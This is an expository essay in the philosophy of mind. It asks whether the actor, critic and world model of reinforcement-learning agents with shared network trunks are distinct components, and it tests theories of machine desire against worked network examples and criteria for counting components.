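# Shared network trunks and whether actor, critic and world model are distinct components

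## What shared trunks are and why they matter for machine desire

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. The agent may play Go, steer a robot arm or balance a pole on a cart. Many agents are neural networks with two outputs. One gives the probability of each possible action, and the other estimates the total score the agent will earn from that point on. In many designs, the two outputs share most of their weights, called the trunk, and each has only a thin final layer of its own.

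Philosophers have begun to ask whether such agents could have desires. On some theories of desire, the answer depends on the agent's mechanism, and so on which part of the agent does the desiring. But an agent with a shared trunk may not have separate parts to choose between.

### Reward, policy, value and world model

Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses coffee to distinguish reward from expected value. Drinking the coffee is worthwhile in itself. Grinding the beans is not, but it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

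Suppose a person in a kitchen can either grind fresh beans, which ends in a cup worth 10 points, or spoon instant coffee from a jar, which ends in a cup worth 4. The points are the *reward*, and they arrive only with the drinking. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the person observes to probabilities of actions; for now, let it be a coin toss. The *value function* gives the total reward to expect from a situation if the person keeps to that policy. (Later rewards usually count for less, which the example ignores.) The value of standing in the kitchen is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The *advantage* of an action is the amount by which it beats that average: +3 for grinding, −3 for the jar. In symbols,

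A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the value of situation s and Q(s, a) is the reward to expect after taking action a there. Learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. As grinding becomes the rule, the value of the kitchen climbs towards 10 and the advantage of grinding shrinks towards zero.

A *world model* predicts what will happen next, usually given an action. A person with one can work out, without running the grinder, that it is no use when the bag of beans is empty.

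An actor-critic agent learns a policy and a value function side by side. The *actor* maps observations to probabilities of actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from a state. After each step, the learning algorithm compares the critic's old estimate with the reward that arrived plus the critic's estimate for the new state. The difference is the temporal-difference error, which de Font-Reaulx writes as δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s). The algorithm uses this error to correct the critic, and also as a rough estimate of the advantage when adjusting the actor. In the standard form of the method, the critic is used only for training, and the actor selects actions without it.

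### Trunk and heads

Write o for an observation and φ for the *trunk*, the layers whose output several heads read. A *head* is the set of layers after the trunk that produces one kind of output. With f for the policy head and v for the value head, a shared agent computes

policy = f(φ(o)), value = v(φ(o)),

with the same φ in both places. A decoupled agent has two trunks:

policy = f(φ_A(o)), value = v(φ_C(o)).

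A world model can hang on the same trunk as a further head, one that takes φ(o) and an action and returns a prediction.

In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent observes four numbers and pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. If the agent's network has a trunk of two layers with 512 units each, the trunk has 265,216 weights (counting the constant that each unit adds). The policy head, which turns 512 numbers into two action scores, has 1,026 weights, and the value head has 513. Together, the heads contain about 0.6 percent of the network's weights.

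Training usually adds the two heads' errors together, with the critic's error multiplied by a constant. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this sum, so φ receives corrections from both heads. In a decoupled agent, corrections from the value head reach only φ_C and those from the policy head reach only φ_A, though the critic's estimates still help set the size of the actor's corrections.

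### Theories of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts theories of desire by the feature each treats as essential. On the action-based theory, the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On the pleasure-based theory, it is to be disposed to take pleasure in the thing when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. On the reward-based theory, it is to use representations of the thing to drive a certain kind of learning. Each theory has awkward cases. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he takes no pleasure in it and can give no reason for it. The man has the disposition to act but hardly seems to want the radios on. Against the pleasure-based theory, Tan's Brown University thesis, *Can machines have desires?*, cites an experiment in which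 hospitalized heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they rated worthless, but would not do so for saline.

Timothy Schroeder set out the reward theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder developed it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). The theory is about intrinsic desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder say that to desire P intrinsically is "to constitute P as a reward", where a reward is whatever triggers reinforcement learning. The desire consists in being organized so that a representation of P, if it occurs, contributes to a learning signal, so the desire can exist while inactive. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, compares the desire to a light bulb, which is there whether or not it is lit. A representation of P flips the switch, and the lighting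 of the bulb is the learning signal. Pober also repeats Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, a novice dancer who steps backward at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile or the approval behind it.

The case for the theory is largely neuroscientific. In mammals, a set of dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain influences action, pleasure and thought. Schroeder takes this reward system to be the common cause of the effects people associate with desire, and he argues that the system itself carries out learning. Tan describes an experiment in which researchers paired a tone with stimulation of these cells in rats. The rats' auditory cortex reorganized to process that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there. The rats had learned something without acquiring any new behaviour.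 Arpaly and Schroeder liken the result to the discovery that water is H₂O, since both reveal an unfamiliar essence behind familiar signs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a serious difficulty for Schroeder's theory, which implies that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or being inclined to do anything about the weather. Those who think a theory of desire must fit our ordinary ideas about it will regard this as a refutation. Schroeder can accept it because he treats desire as a natural kind, whose nature is for science to discover. The theory can also apply to machines, since it requires representation and learning but neither feeling nor a body.

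A *realizer* is the physical or computational state that plays the role which defines a mental state. A pendulum plays the timekeeping role in one clock and a quartz crystal in another. People can agree on the state but disagree about which role it plays. Carolyn Morillo and Schroeder both point to the dopamine system, but Morillo holds that its activity realizes pleasure, while Schroeder holds that it only causes pleasure. Rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy sweet tastes, which favours Schroeder's view.

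### Choosing a component

Pober disagrees with Arpaly and Schroeder about which state of the reward system realizes desire. The system tracks two quantities, the reward received now and the reward expected next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states of the received-reward stream, while Pober identifies them with states of the expected-reward stream.

Pober's main argument is about timing. In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned to press a lever when a light blinked, and got apple juice for it. Their dopamine cells fired at first when the juice came, and later when the light blinked. Whatever moves the monkey to press must be active before the juice arrives, so a response to received reward comes too late. Arpaly and Schroeder object that a prediction can be true or false and a desire cannot. Pober answers that beliefs and desires may have the same kind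 of content and differ in how one ought to fix a mismatch with the world, by revising the belief or by changing the world to fit the desire. Addiction inflates expected reward, and Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that part of an addict's motivation does not come from desire, which makes the addict less to blame, but this argument fails if desires are states of expected reward.

In reinforcement learning terms, Pober has moved desire from the reward signal to something much like a critic. Haas defends a theory on which desiring something means unconsciously assigning it either reward or expected value. She considers it an advantage that her theory covers instrumental desires, such as the desire to grind beans, which the reward theory leaves out.

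Tan applies the reward theory to an actor-critic agent playing CartPole, and describes the model as "two agents which work together". The trained agent keeps the pole up whichever way it tips, it does so because feedback has stabilized the behaviour, and it exploits internal quantities that correlate with conditions relevant to the task. Tan concludes from this, using Nicholas Shea's account of representation, that these quantities have content. One of them, the reward r, produces a learning signal that makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions that led to it, which is enough for desire according to the reward theory.

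The argument depends on details that differ between implementations. In Tan's description, the actor takes the critic's estimate for each action as an input. In the algorithm usually called A2C (advantage actor-critic), the actor receives only the observation, and the critic's estimate is used afterwards, in the training update. The reward normally comes from the environment's code, not from either network, so it is unclear which part of the agent represents anything as a reward, or whether only the training procedure handles it.

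Ringer (2023) makes this point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, he writes, the model acts through a batch of episodes, a reward function scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make good actions more likely. The model never receives the score. He compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from those that do, which produces a dog that sits without any dog being given a biscuit. He also cites agents trained on a video game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still went right. Reward had selected a policy that fitted the training levels but did not include the goal "get more reward". *Reward is not the optimization target*, the essay that Ringer restates, also attributes any thinking the agent does to its policy network. On this view, if such an agent has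 desires, we should look for them in the actor.

A critic alone does not change this picture, because its estimates affect the size and direction of the update, not the choice of action. Planning agents are different. MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches through possible futures with a learned model, favours plans that its own value function scores highly. The search can plausibly be said to want such plans, even though they may not earn high reward. World models also matter here. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search forward with a model of the environment are capable of something that may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

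Human psychology can suggest that preferences are located in the critic. If dopamine carries a critic's evaluations, then a liking for coffee and a commitment to freedom might both be outputs of something like a value head that reads rich representations from the rest of the brain. Heroin is the standard difficulty for this view, because it would produce a very large reward signal in almost anyone, yet most people do not want it. One explanation is that the aversion is in the actor, as a product of the person's history. Another is that the critic still determines what the person wants, because it trained the actor and because it assigns a low value to the squalid future that the person foresees when considering the drug.

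All of these positions assume that actor, critic and world model are different things. Weight sharing challenges that assumption, and Ringer's picture in particular. The critic learns from reward, and in a shared agent its corrections also change layers that the actor uses. The objection is that the actor then has, for most practical purposes, all the information about reward that it needs. The critic's corrections do reach the shared layers, but they don't give the actor a reward while it acts. Reward also affects a decoupled actor's weights, since it sets the size of each policy update. With sharing, the actor's inputs also include features learned for predicting reward when it chooses an action.

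### The argument from sharing

The same fact about weights supports the more radical conclusion that there are not two candidates at all. This argument from sharing has two premises.

1. In an agent with a shared trunk, the actor and the critic have most of their parts in common.
2. Distinct realizers have no parts in common.

Therefore the actor and the critic of such an agent are not distinct realizers.

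In the CartPole network above, the actor is the trunk plus the policy head and the critic is the trunk plus the value head, so each shares more than 99.6 percent of its weights with the other. The same reasoning applies to a world model on the same trunk. The second premise is a criterion for telling components apart, and there are competing criteria.

The conclusion can mean two things. On the one-realizer reading, if the agent has desires, a single state or structure realizes them, and a philosopher who points to the actor and one who points to the critic are pointing at the same thing. Similarly, if a firm's sales and service departments consist of the same thirty people, an outsider might say that the firm really has one department, which does both jobs. On the other reading, there is no fact about which component realizes the agent's desires, so "the critic realizes them" is neither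 true nor false. In the firm's case, the outsider might say that there is no fact about which department closed a given deal.

The stated conclusion entails neither reading. The claim that there is a single realizer also requires that something in the agent realizes a desire. The claim that there is no fact about the realizer requires that nothing else about the actor and the critic, such as what they do or how they came to do it, settles what realizes the desire. If there is a single realizer, Tan can still ascribe desires to the agent, and only the question of where they are goes away. If there is no fact about the realizer, the reward theory is harder to apply to such agents, because it identifies a desire with a particular state that drives learning.

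## Criteria for telling one component from another

The second premise of the argument from sharing, that distinct realizers have no parts in common, is a criterion for counting components. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed other criteria, most of them with brains in mind. These criteria give different answers even for a network small enough to work out by hand.

### A network with two trunk units

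Suppose an agent observes a single number, x, and either acts or waits. Its trunk has two units:

h₁ = w₁x and h₂ = w₂x.

The actor doubles h₁ to get a score called the logit, which it converts into a probability of acting, P(act) = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The critic's value estimate is h₁ + 2h₂. So the actor's read-out weights on units h₁ and h₂ are (2, 0), and the critic's are (1, 2).

Let x = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = 1. Both units then output 1, the logit is 2, P(act) is 0.881 and the value is 3. An experimenter can remove a unit by setting its output to zero, or shift the pair of outputs along a direction. The direction (0, 1) raises h₂ and leaves h₁ unchanged. The direction (2, −1) raises h₁ by 2 for every 1 it lowers h₂.

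| Change to the trunk's output | h₁, h₂ | P(act) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0.881 | 3 |
| Remove h₁ | 0, 1 | 0.500 | 2 |
| Remove h₂ | 1, 0 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Half a step along (0, 1) | 1, 1.5 | 0.881 | 4 |
| Half a step along (2, −1) | 2, 0.5 | 0.982 | 3 |

Removing h₂ affects only the value, while removing h₁ affects both the value and the policy. Shifting (h₁, h₂) along (2, −1) affects only the policy, because the increase in value through h₁ cancels the decrease through h₂.

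### Separate parts

Under the strictest criterion, two components are distinct only if they share no weights. The idea comes from ordinary machines. Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* quotes the philosopher Weiskopf, who says the usual image of a mechanism suggests "discrete parts, each of which carries out a dedicated function". Weiskopf adds that a system becomes less of a mechanism as its parts get harder to separate without losing their functions.

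The actor and the critic in the two-unit network fail this test because both depend on w₁. The CartPole agent fails it much more severely because more than 99 percent of its weights are in the trunk.

The usual objection to requiring that distinct components share no parts is that brains don't meet this requirement either. According to a review that Burnston cites, the average area of the cortex takes part in at least nine different types of task. If distinct components could not share tissue, neuroscientists would have to stop distinguishing most of the systems they study.

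The criterion also implies that if an agent with a shared trunk has one realizer of desire, copying the trunk could give it two, which seems strange. An engineer can copy the trunk and attach one head to each copy. The new network gives the same policy and value for every observation, so the agent behaves as before, but its actor and critic share no weights. For the CartPole agent, the copy adds 265,216 weights.

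A defender can reply that a realizer is a particular state, so copying it does create a second realizer, just as photocopying a map produces a second map with nothing new on it. This is a fair reply if we care about how a computation is stored, but it is less convincing if we care about what the computation does.

### Weak coupling

Herbert Simon proposed a less strict test in 1962. In what he called a nearly decomposable system, components may affect one another, but interactions within each component are much stronger than those between components. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and only thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature within hours, but the whole building takes days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently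 over a short period, and depends on the other rooms only in an aggregate way over a long one.

Simon's test can be applied to the small network by grouping h₁ with the actor's output and h₂ with the critic's. The links inside the two groups both have a weight of 2, and the one link between the groups, from h₁ to the value, has a weight of 1. This link is half as strong as the internal ones, which is hardly weak. If its weight were 0.01, most people would call the network nearly decomposable. Near-decomposability is therefore a matter of degree, and somebody has to choose the cut-off.

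The test is more useful for comparing short-run and long-run influence. In A2C, the actor-critic algorithm described earlier, the critic plays no part in choosing a single action, but it shapes the actor over many updates. The rooms are likewise independent in the short run but not in the long run. The resemblance is close in a decoupled agent, because the critic influences the actor through only one number per step, the temporal-difference error. In a shared agent, the critic's error can also adjust each trunk weight by a different amount, so the critic's long-run influence is much more detailed than an aggregate.

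John Haugeland's version of weak coupling concerns the interfaces between components. Aizawa reports in the blog post *Haugeland on Systems* that Haugeland defines a component as a relatively independent and self-contained portion of a system that interacts with other components only through interfaces. An interface is a point of contact where the interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple".

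By Haugeland's definition, the CartPole agent has three components: the trunk, the policy head and the value head. The interface between the trunk and each head is a list of 512 numbers. The actor and the critic each consist of the trunk plus a head, so they are not components in this sense, because they overlap in the trunk rather than meeting at an interface.

Aizawa objects that the definition excludes systems that scientists recognize. Anatomy textbooks describe a muscular system, yet the muscles that turn the eye have no interface with the muscles of the calf. He suggests that they are united partly by a common function and a common underlying mechanism. A commenter on the post replied that two mobile phones of the same model share both but do not form a system. Another said that the muscles are a collection, not a system.

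Clark (2007), in *Re-Inventing Ourselves*, accepts that interfaces divide components but denies that the traffic across them must be simple. He imagines computers joined by a network so fast that they sometimes work as a single resource. They remain distinct machines because each can be unplugged at a well-defined point and then work alone or join another network. Clark's criterion is whether a component can be detached. The CartPole agent's value head can be, since deleting its 513 weights leaves the policy unchanged, but the critic as a whole can't, because deleting the trunk along with the head would destroy the actor.

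### Separate modifiability

The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, defines two parts of a process, A and B, as modules if and only if each can be changed without changing the other. To show this experimentally, a researcher looks for two factors, F and G, such that changing F affects A but not B, and changing G affects B but not A. The absence of an effect also has to be general, so if G does not affect A, this should hold at every level of F within an appropriate range.

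Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, describes an experiment by Osman and colleagues in which people saw a letter or a digit on the left or right of a screen. The position determined which hand they should use, and the category determined whether they should respond. From electrical activity over the motor cortex, the researchers estimated how long people took to select a hand and how long they took to decide whether to respond. Pairing each position with the opposite hand lengthened the selection by 121 milliseconds and the decision by about 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart lengthened the decision by 43 milliseconds and the selection by 2.5. Sternberg concludes that the two processes are separately modifiable, but warns that with only six participants, the true effect behind the 2.5-millisecond estimate could be as large as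 15 milliseconds.

A pattern like this, in which one change affects only A and another affects only B, is a *double dissociation*. In the last two rows of the table, the direction (0, 1) changes only the value, and (2, −1) changes only the policy. Here the arithmetic guarantees that the other output stays the same for every x.

The result doesn't depend on convenient numbers. Write **a** for the actor's read-out weights and **c** for the critic's. A shift **d** in the trunk's output changes the logit by **a**·**d** (multiply matching entries and add the products) and the value by **c**·**d**. To change only the value, take **c** and subtract whatever part of it lies along **a**:

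**d** = **c** − (**a**·**c** / **a**·**a**) **a**.

In the example this is (1, 2) − (2/4)(2, 0) = (0, 2), which points along (0, 1). Exchanging **a** and **c** gives (2, 0) − (2/5)(1, 2) = (1.6, −0.8), which points along (2, −1). The method fails only when the two read-outs are parallel. The subtraction then leaves zero, and the value is a constant multiple of the logit.

A shared trunk allows a double dissociation whenever the two read-outs are not parallel. With many units, parallel read-outs are very unlikely unless something forces them to align. The CartPole agent's policy depends only on the difference between two action scores, so the actor effectively has one read-out, as does the critic. If these are not parallel, 510 of the 512 dimensions of the trunk's output affect neither. An agent with more actions has more policy read-outs, and a double dissociation then requires that the value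 read-out not be a linear combination of them.

Almost every shared agent will therefore pass Sternberg's test if the experimenter is allowed to push the trunk in any direction. This could mean either that their actors and critics really are distinct or that the test is too easy.

Neuropsychologists have had much the same argument about brain damage. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, they have traditionally inferred that A and B depend on separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a neural network that produced this pattern when he damaged it, though it had no such modules. *Commentary on Thomas* explains how. Plaut trained the network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, using connections that ran forward and others that looped back. He gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract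 ones, so the concrete words made better use of the looping connections and depended less on the forward ones. Damage to the looping connections therefore mainly hurt concrete words, and damage to the forward ones mainly hurt abstract words, although neither set of connections was reserved for either kind of word.

Juola and Plunkett are more critical in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argue that these came from the tails of an ordinary bell curve of performance. If researchers damage enough copies of a network at random, a few copies will happen to be unusually bad at one task and a few at the other. That explanation doesn't apply to the two-unit network, where the dissociation is exact. Plaut's does, because the two outputs depend on the same two units with different weights,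 which is enough to produce the dissociation. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable way to uncover cognitive structure, and that each case must be judged alongside the other evidence about it.

Sternberg can accept much of this because he distinguishes processes, which happen over time and are laid out in a flow chart, from processors, which are parts of a machine and are laid out in a circuit diagram. One processor may carry out two processes, so the actor and the critic of a shared agent could be two processes that run mostly on one processor. Whether they then have distinct realizers depends on whether a realizer is a process or the thing that carries it out, which the functional definition given earlier leaves open.

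### States that the agent never enters

In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, a commentary on an article by Sternberg, Henson (2011) asks what patterns in data would count as evidence for more than one module. One of his examples is a study in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than a target. Response times depended on the distance between the numbers and on whether the number appeared as a numeral or a word, and the two effects added up. Two successive processes would produce this pattern, but Henson shows that a single process would too, if its output depended on a weighted sum of the two factors. Better evidence comes from two measurements that don't always change in the same direction. If both rise between the first condition and the second, and then one rises and the other falls between the second and the third, a single process can't easily explain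 the result.

The policy and the value are two such measurements. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the logit is 2x and the value is 3x, so they rise and fall together for every observation. An experimenter who can change only what the agent observes will therefore never find evidence for two modules in this network by Henson's standard.

The dissociation appears only when someone intervenes directly on the trunk. As long as the weights stay the same, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so the agent never enters the altered states in the table, such as (1, 1.5) and (2, 0.5). One could disregard these states, because Sternberg requires invariance only within appropriate ranges, and a state that no observation can produce might well fall outside them. On this view, the actor and critic of the small network are not separately modifiable.

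The other reaction is that an intervention can show how something is built even if it would never happen naturally. Pulling the spark plugs out of a moving car would show what they are for, even though no driver does this. Further training could also bring the agent into such a state. If w₂ grew to 1.5, the observation x = 1 would produce exactly (1, 1.5).

The problem is less severe in a larger agent, because varied observations move the trunk's output in many directions, but it remains. An experimenter who pushes a trained network along a computed direction should compare the resulting state with those that real observations produce. If it resembles none of them, the heads' response may be poor evidence of how they work in normal use.

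### Units and directions

The table gives h₂ to the critic, since removing it changes only the value. That verdict depends on how one chooses to describe the trunk. Turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the two units become

u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and u₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

The logit is now 1.414u₁ − 1.414u₂, and the value is 2.121u₁ + 0.707u₂. These formulas give the same policy and value as before for every x, but no unit now belongs to the critic alone. Removing u₁ takes the logit and the value to zero. Removing u₂ changes neither, because u₂ is already zero when the original weights are equal, but moving it away from zero changes both. An experimenter who removed the new units one at a time would conclude that u₁ alone produces both outputs.

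After the rotation, the direction that changes only the value is (0.707, 0.707) and the direction that changes only the policy is (0.707, −2.121). Moving along them has the same effects as before. So the claim that a direction changes the value and not the policy doesn't depend on the coordinates, unlike the claim that a unit belongs to the critic. The weak-coupling test also depends on the coordinates when someone applies it unit by unit. In the original coordinates, one of the four links to the outputs had zero weight. After the rotation none does, which removes the basis for the grouping that seemed natural.

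The original units are more plausible components in real networks than this example suggests. Most real networks pass each unit's output through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with rotated units would then compute something different, so the choice of axes is not arbitrary. Even so, Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a philosophical paper on explaining AI systems, argues that single neurons are often poor units of analysis. It is hard to tell what a neuron contributes to the network's behaviour by studying it in isolation, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead. Some methods search for these patterns automatically, without using information about which heads the network has.

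### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver's criterion is for deciding what belongs to the mechanism for a given activity. In a comment on Aizawa's post, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini summarizes it roughly as saying that something is a component of a mechanism if and only if it is part of the mechanism in space and time, intervening on the part can change (or "wiggle") the whole, and intervening on the whole can change the part. Rabiza reproduces Craver's diagram, which shows a system and its activity at the top and the parts with their own activities underneath.

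When the activity is choosing whether to act, h₁ is part of the mechanism because changing h₁ changes P(act), and raising P(act) by giving the agent a larger x raises h₁. Changing h₂ doesn't affect P(act), so h₂ isn't part of that mechanism. Both units are part of the mechanism for estimating value. The two mechanisms therefore share h₁, which Craver's criterion allows.

The standard objection concerns the half of the test that runs from the whole to the part. The choosing is made up of what the parts do, so it is hard to see how anyone could intervene on the choosing first and then watch the parts respond. In the example, the only convenient way to change the choosing was to change x. But x changes h₁ on its way to changing P(act), so this one intervention alters the part and the whole together and is not evidence that the whole affects the part. A larger x also raises h₂, although h₂ plays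 no role in the choice. The other half of the test, from part to whole, excluded h₂, and the separate-modifiability test already uses that kind of intervention.

Aizawa raised a second difficulty with the example of two mobile phones treated as a single whole. Each phone is a part of the pair, wiggling the pair wiggles each phone, and wiggling either phone wiggles the pair. Taken literally, Piccinini's version of the criterion makes the pair a mechanism with two components. Craver's criterion requires a genuine activity as a starting point. In an agent, it can be used to identify which weights take part in choosing and which in estimating value, but only after someone has decided that choosing and estimating value are two activities.

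### Training function

The criteria so far concern what a network does now. Another approach considers how it came to be that way. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because evolution preserved hearts for that effect. Philosophers call this a selected-effect account of function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the wider idea that histories of learning or selection set the standards by which something succeeds or fails. Philosophers have also used this idea to explain representation and mental states.

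Butlin discusses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. While it learned to label pictures, some pattern of activity in it may have come to correlate with pandas. Because of that correlation, training then tended to preserve the weights through which the pattern led to the label "panda". On the training-function criterion, that history determines what the weights are for, so a critic consists of the weights that training adjusted to predict reward, and an actor consists of those it adjusted to favour better actions.

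For the heads this works well, because each head receives corrections from only one error. The trunk is harder. Suppose the next training step uses only the critic's error, and changes only the trunk. The critic's target is 5 and its estimate is 3. The loss is half the squared error, ½(5 − 3)² = 2. A small increase in w₁ raises the value at a rate of 1, and a small increase in w₂ raises it at a rate of 2. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore gives

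w₁ = 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 1.2,
w₂ = 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 1.4.

The value is now 1.2 + 2 × 1.4 = 4, which is closer to the target. The logit has risen from 2 to 2.4, which raises P(act) from 0.881 to 0.917, although this step included no assessment of whether acting was a good idea. On a selected-effect account, the change in the policy is a by-product, like the noise a heart makes.

The size of the by-product follows a simple rule. One step on the critic's error changes the logit by

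step size × error × (**a**·**c**) × x²,

which here is 0.1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4. It is zero for every error only if **a**·**c** is zero, that is, if the two read-outs are at right angles. In the example the angle between them is about 63 degrees. This is a much stricter condition than the one for a double dissociation, which requires only that the read-outs are not parallel. An experimenter can find a direction that changes the value and leaves the policy alone, but gradient descent doesn't look for that direction. It moves the trunk along **c**, whatever else depends on it.

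Engineers can block the effect with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction that prevents a training error from changing the weights before a chosen point in the network. If they place it between the trunk and the value head, training the critic treats h₁ and h₂ as fixed and changes only the critic's read-out. With the same target and step size, the read-out goes from (1, 2) to (1.2, 2.2), the value rises to 3.4, and P(act) stays at 0.881. The critic improves less than it did without the stop-gradient because it can't change the features the trunk supplies.

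The stop-gradient blocks only the critic's error. The actor's error still changes the trunk, which the critic also uses, so if the actor's training raises w₁ by 0.1, the value estimate rises by 0.1 too. A second stop-gradient in front of the policy head would prevent this, but then neither error would train the trunk.

The training-function and separate-parts criteria also give different results when a network has a stop-gradient. If one sits in front of the value head throughout training, only the actor's error shapes the trunk. The training-function criterion then assigns the whole trunk to the actor and only a thin head that uses it to the critic, so the two components don't overlap. Without the stop-gradient, both errors shape the trunk, and the same criterion assigns it to both components. Yet the stop-gradient changes none of the network's connections, and for any given weights the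 network produces the same outputs with or without it.

The best-known objection to historical accounts of function involves accidental duplicates. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling an exact replica of him by chance. The replica's heart pumps blood, but evolution never selected it for anything, so a strict selected-effect account implies that it has no function. Similarly, if someone happened to type trunk weights of 1.2 and 1.4 into the two-unit network, the resulting agent would be identical to the trained one, and it would be odd to deny that it has a critic. Butlin reports Daniel Dennett's related objection to Fred Dretske's theory of agency, which requires that an agent's behaviour come from learning. Dennett asked why evolution or design wouldn't do as well. Part of the answer is that thermostats would count as agents without this requirement.

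Defenders of historical accounts can accept the odd result, just as we accept that a perfect forgery of a banknote is worthless even though inspecting the paper would not show why. They also don't have to extend that result to ordinary copies of a trained network. A copy has its weights because training shaped the original, so its history includes that training.

### Output use

The last criterion distinguishes components by which later process uses their output. The idea comes from consumer-based accounts of representation, which explain what an internal state represents by how other parts of the system use it. Butlin illustrates a similar idea from Dretske with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Before the bird learns this, its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. That state carries information about pellets, as a tree's rings carry information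 about its age. For Dretske, the state represents pellets only once learning connects it to pecking and the bird begins to use it as an indicator of them.

This criterion separates the heads of an A2C agent cleanly. The procedure that selects an action uses the policy, and the training algorithm uses the value to calculate the temporal-difference error. In the trunk, only the critic uses h₂, but both the actor and the critic use h₁, so the criterion assigns h₂ to the critic and h₁ to both. The training-function criterion gave a different answer after the step on the critic's error alone, because the latest changes to w₁ and w₂ both served the critic, even though the actor also uses w₁.

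This criterion fits the theories of desire more directly than the other five do. The action-based theory concerns states that move an agent to act, and the reward theory concerns states that drive learning. Both are about a state's effects, so someone who holds either has a reason to ask where an output goes.

Identifying components by their use is difficult because a component's uses can change while the component stays the same. When training ends, nothing uses the critic's value estimates any more. The critic's weights remain and would give the same estimates, but by this criterion there is no longer a critic. If a programmer then adds a search procedure that picks whichever future the value function scores highest, the same weights become part of how the agent decides what to do. Historical accounts of use can avoid this problem by treating the value head as still being for training,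 since that was its use while it developed. But they bring back the problem of the accidental duplicate.

The number of components also depends on what counts as a user. The trunk's second layer uses the output of the first, and each unit in that layer uses the outputs of many others. Treating all of these as users would produce hundreds of components. There are only two if we have already decided that selecting actions and training the network are the uses that matter.

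### Whether distinct components may overlap

The separate-parts criterion rules out any overlap between distinct components, and so does Haugeland's version of weak coupling, on which components meet only at interfaces. The criteria of separate modifiability, mutual manipulability, training function and output use all allow overlap. Overlap is common in everyday life. For example, two bus routes that follow the same streets for nine miles and separate in the tenth are still two routes, even though a road closure in the first nine miles stops both.

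Components that overlap must differ in what they do to count as separate. The actor and critic of a shared agent are trivially distinct because the policy head is part of only the actor, but that doesn't establish much. A cup is not identical to the same cup without its handle, yet nobody would count two cups on the table. Two bus routes that share a road count as two because they take passengers to different places. If the actor and critic differ in function, the parts they share are a matter of how the system carries out those functions.

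Burnston defends this sort of view for the brain against philosophers he calls holists, who argue that complex systems can't be decomposed into parts with functions. Their reason is that what a part does may depend on events outside it, on finely timed interactions with other parts, and on the structure of the whole network. They conclude that such systems can't be explained in terms of their mechanisms either.

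Burnston replies that the inference assumes *atomism*, the view that one should specify a part's function with little reference to the surrounding system, and that the functions of the parts explain the system's behaviour, not the other way round. Together, these claims imply that each part has a single function in every context. Burnston agrees that complexity refutes atomism, but he thinks a weaker kind of decomposition, which he calls *contextualist*, survives. It requires that we can say what function a part performs within a given context, and that different parts have different profiles, meaning that their functions vary in different ways as the context changes.

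His main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as processing motion. Its cells also respond to depth. Their responses predict an animal's judgements of depth much as they predict its judgements of motion, and stimulating the area with small currents can alter those judgements. MT can't be divided into motion cells and depth cells, because 94 percent of its cells respond selectively to both, and the map of depth across the area cuts across the map of motion. MT still differs from the neighbouring area V4, because the two areas represent different ranges of features and do so in different contexts.

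In a second case, Canolty and colleagues recorded from motor cortex cells in monkeys that performed two tasks, reaching for a target with an arm and moving a cursor through an electrode in the brain. The researchers placed the electrode so that the same cells served both tasks. Individual cells' firing followed the brain's background rhythm differently in the two tasks, and the patterns were repeatable. Burnston sees this as a single part changing function, the kind of change that holists take to rule out decomposition. Yet the researchers could say what the cells were doing in each task and begin to explain how they switched.

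The two-unit network satisfies Burnston's conditions if acting and learning count as two contexts. While the agent acts, h₁ contributes to the policy and h₂ does nothing that matters, because no process is using the value. While the agent learns, both units contribute to the value and so to the error. The units therefore have different profiles across the two contexts, even though h₁ does not have the same job in both, as atomism would require.

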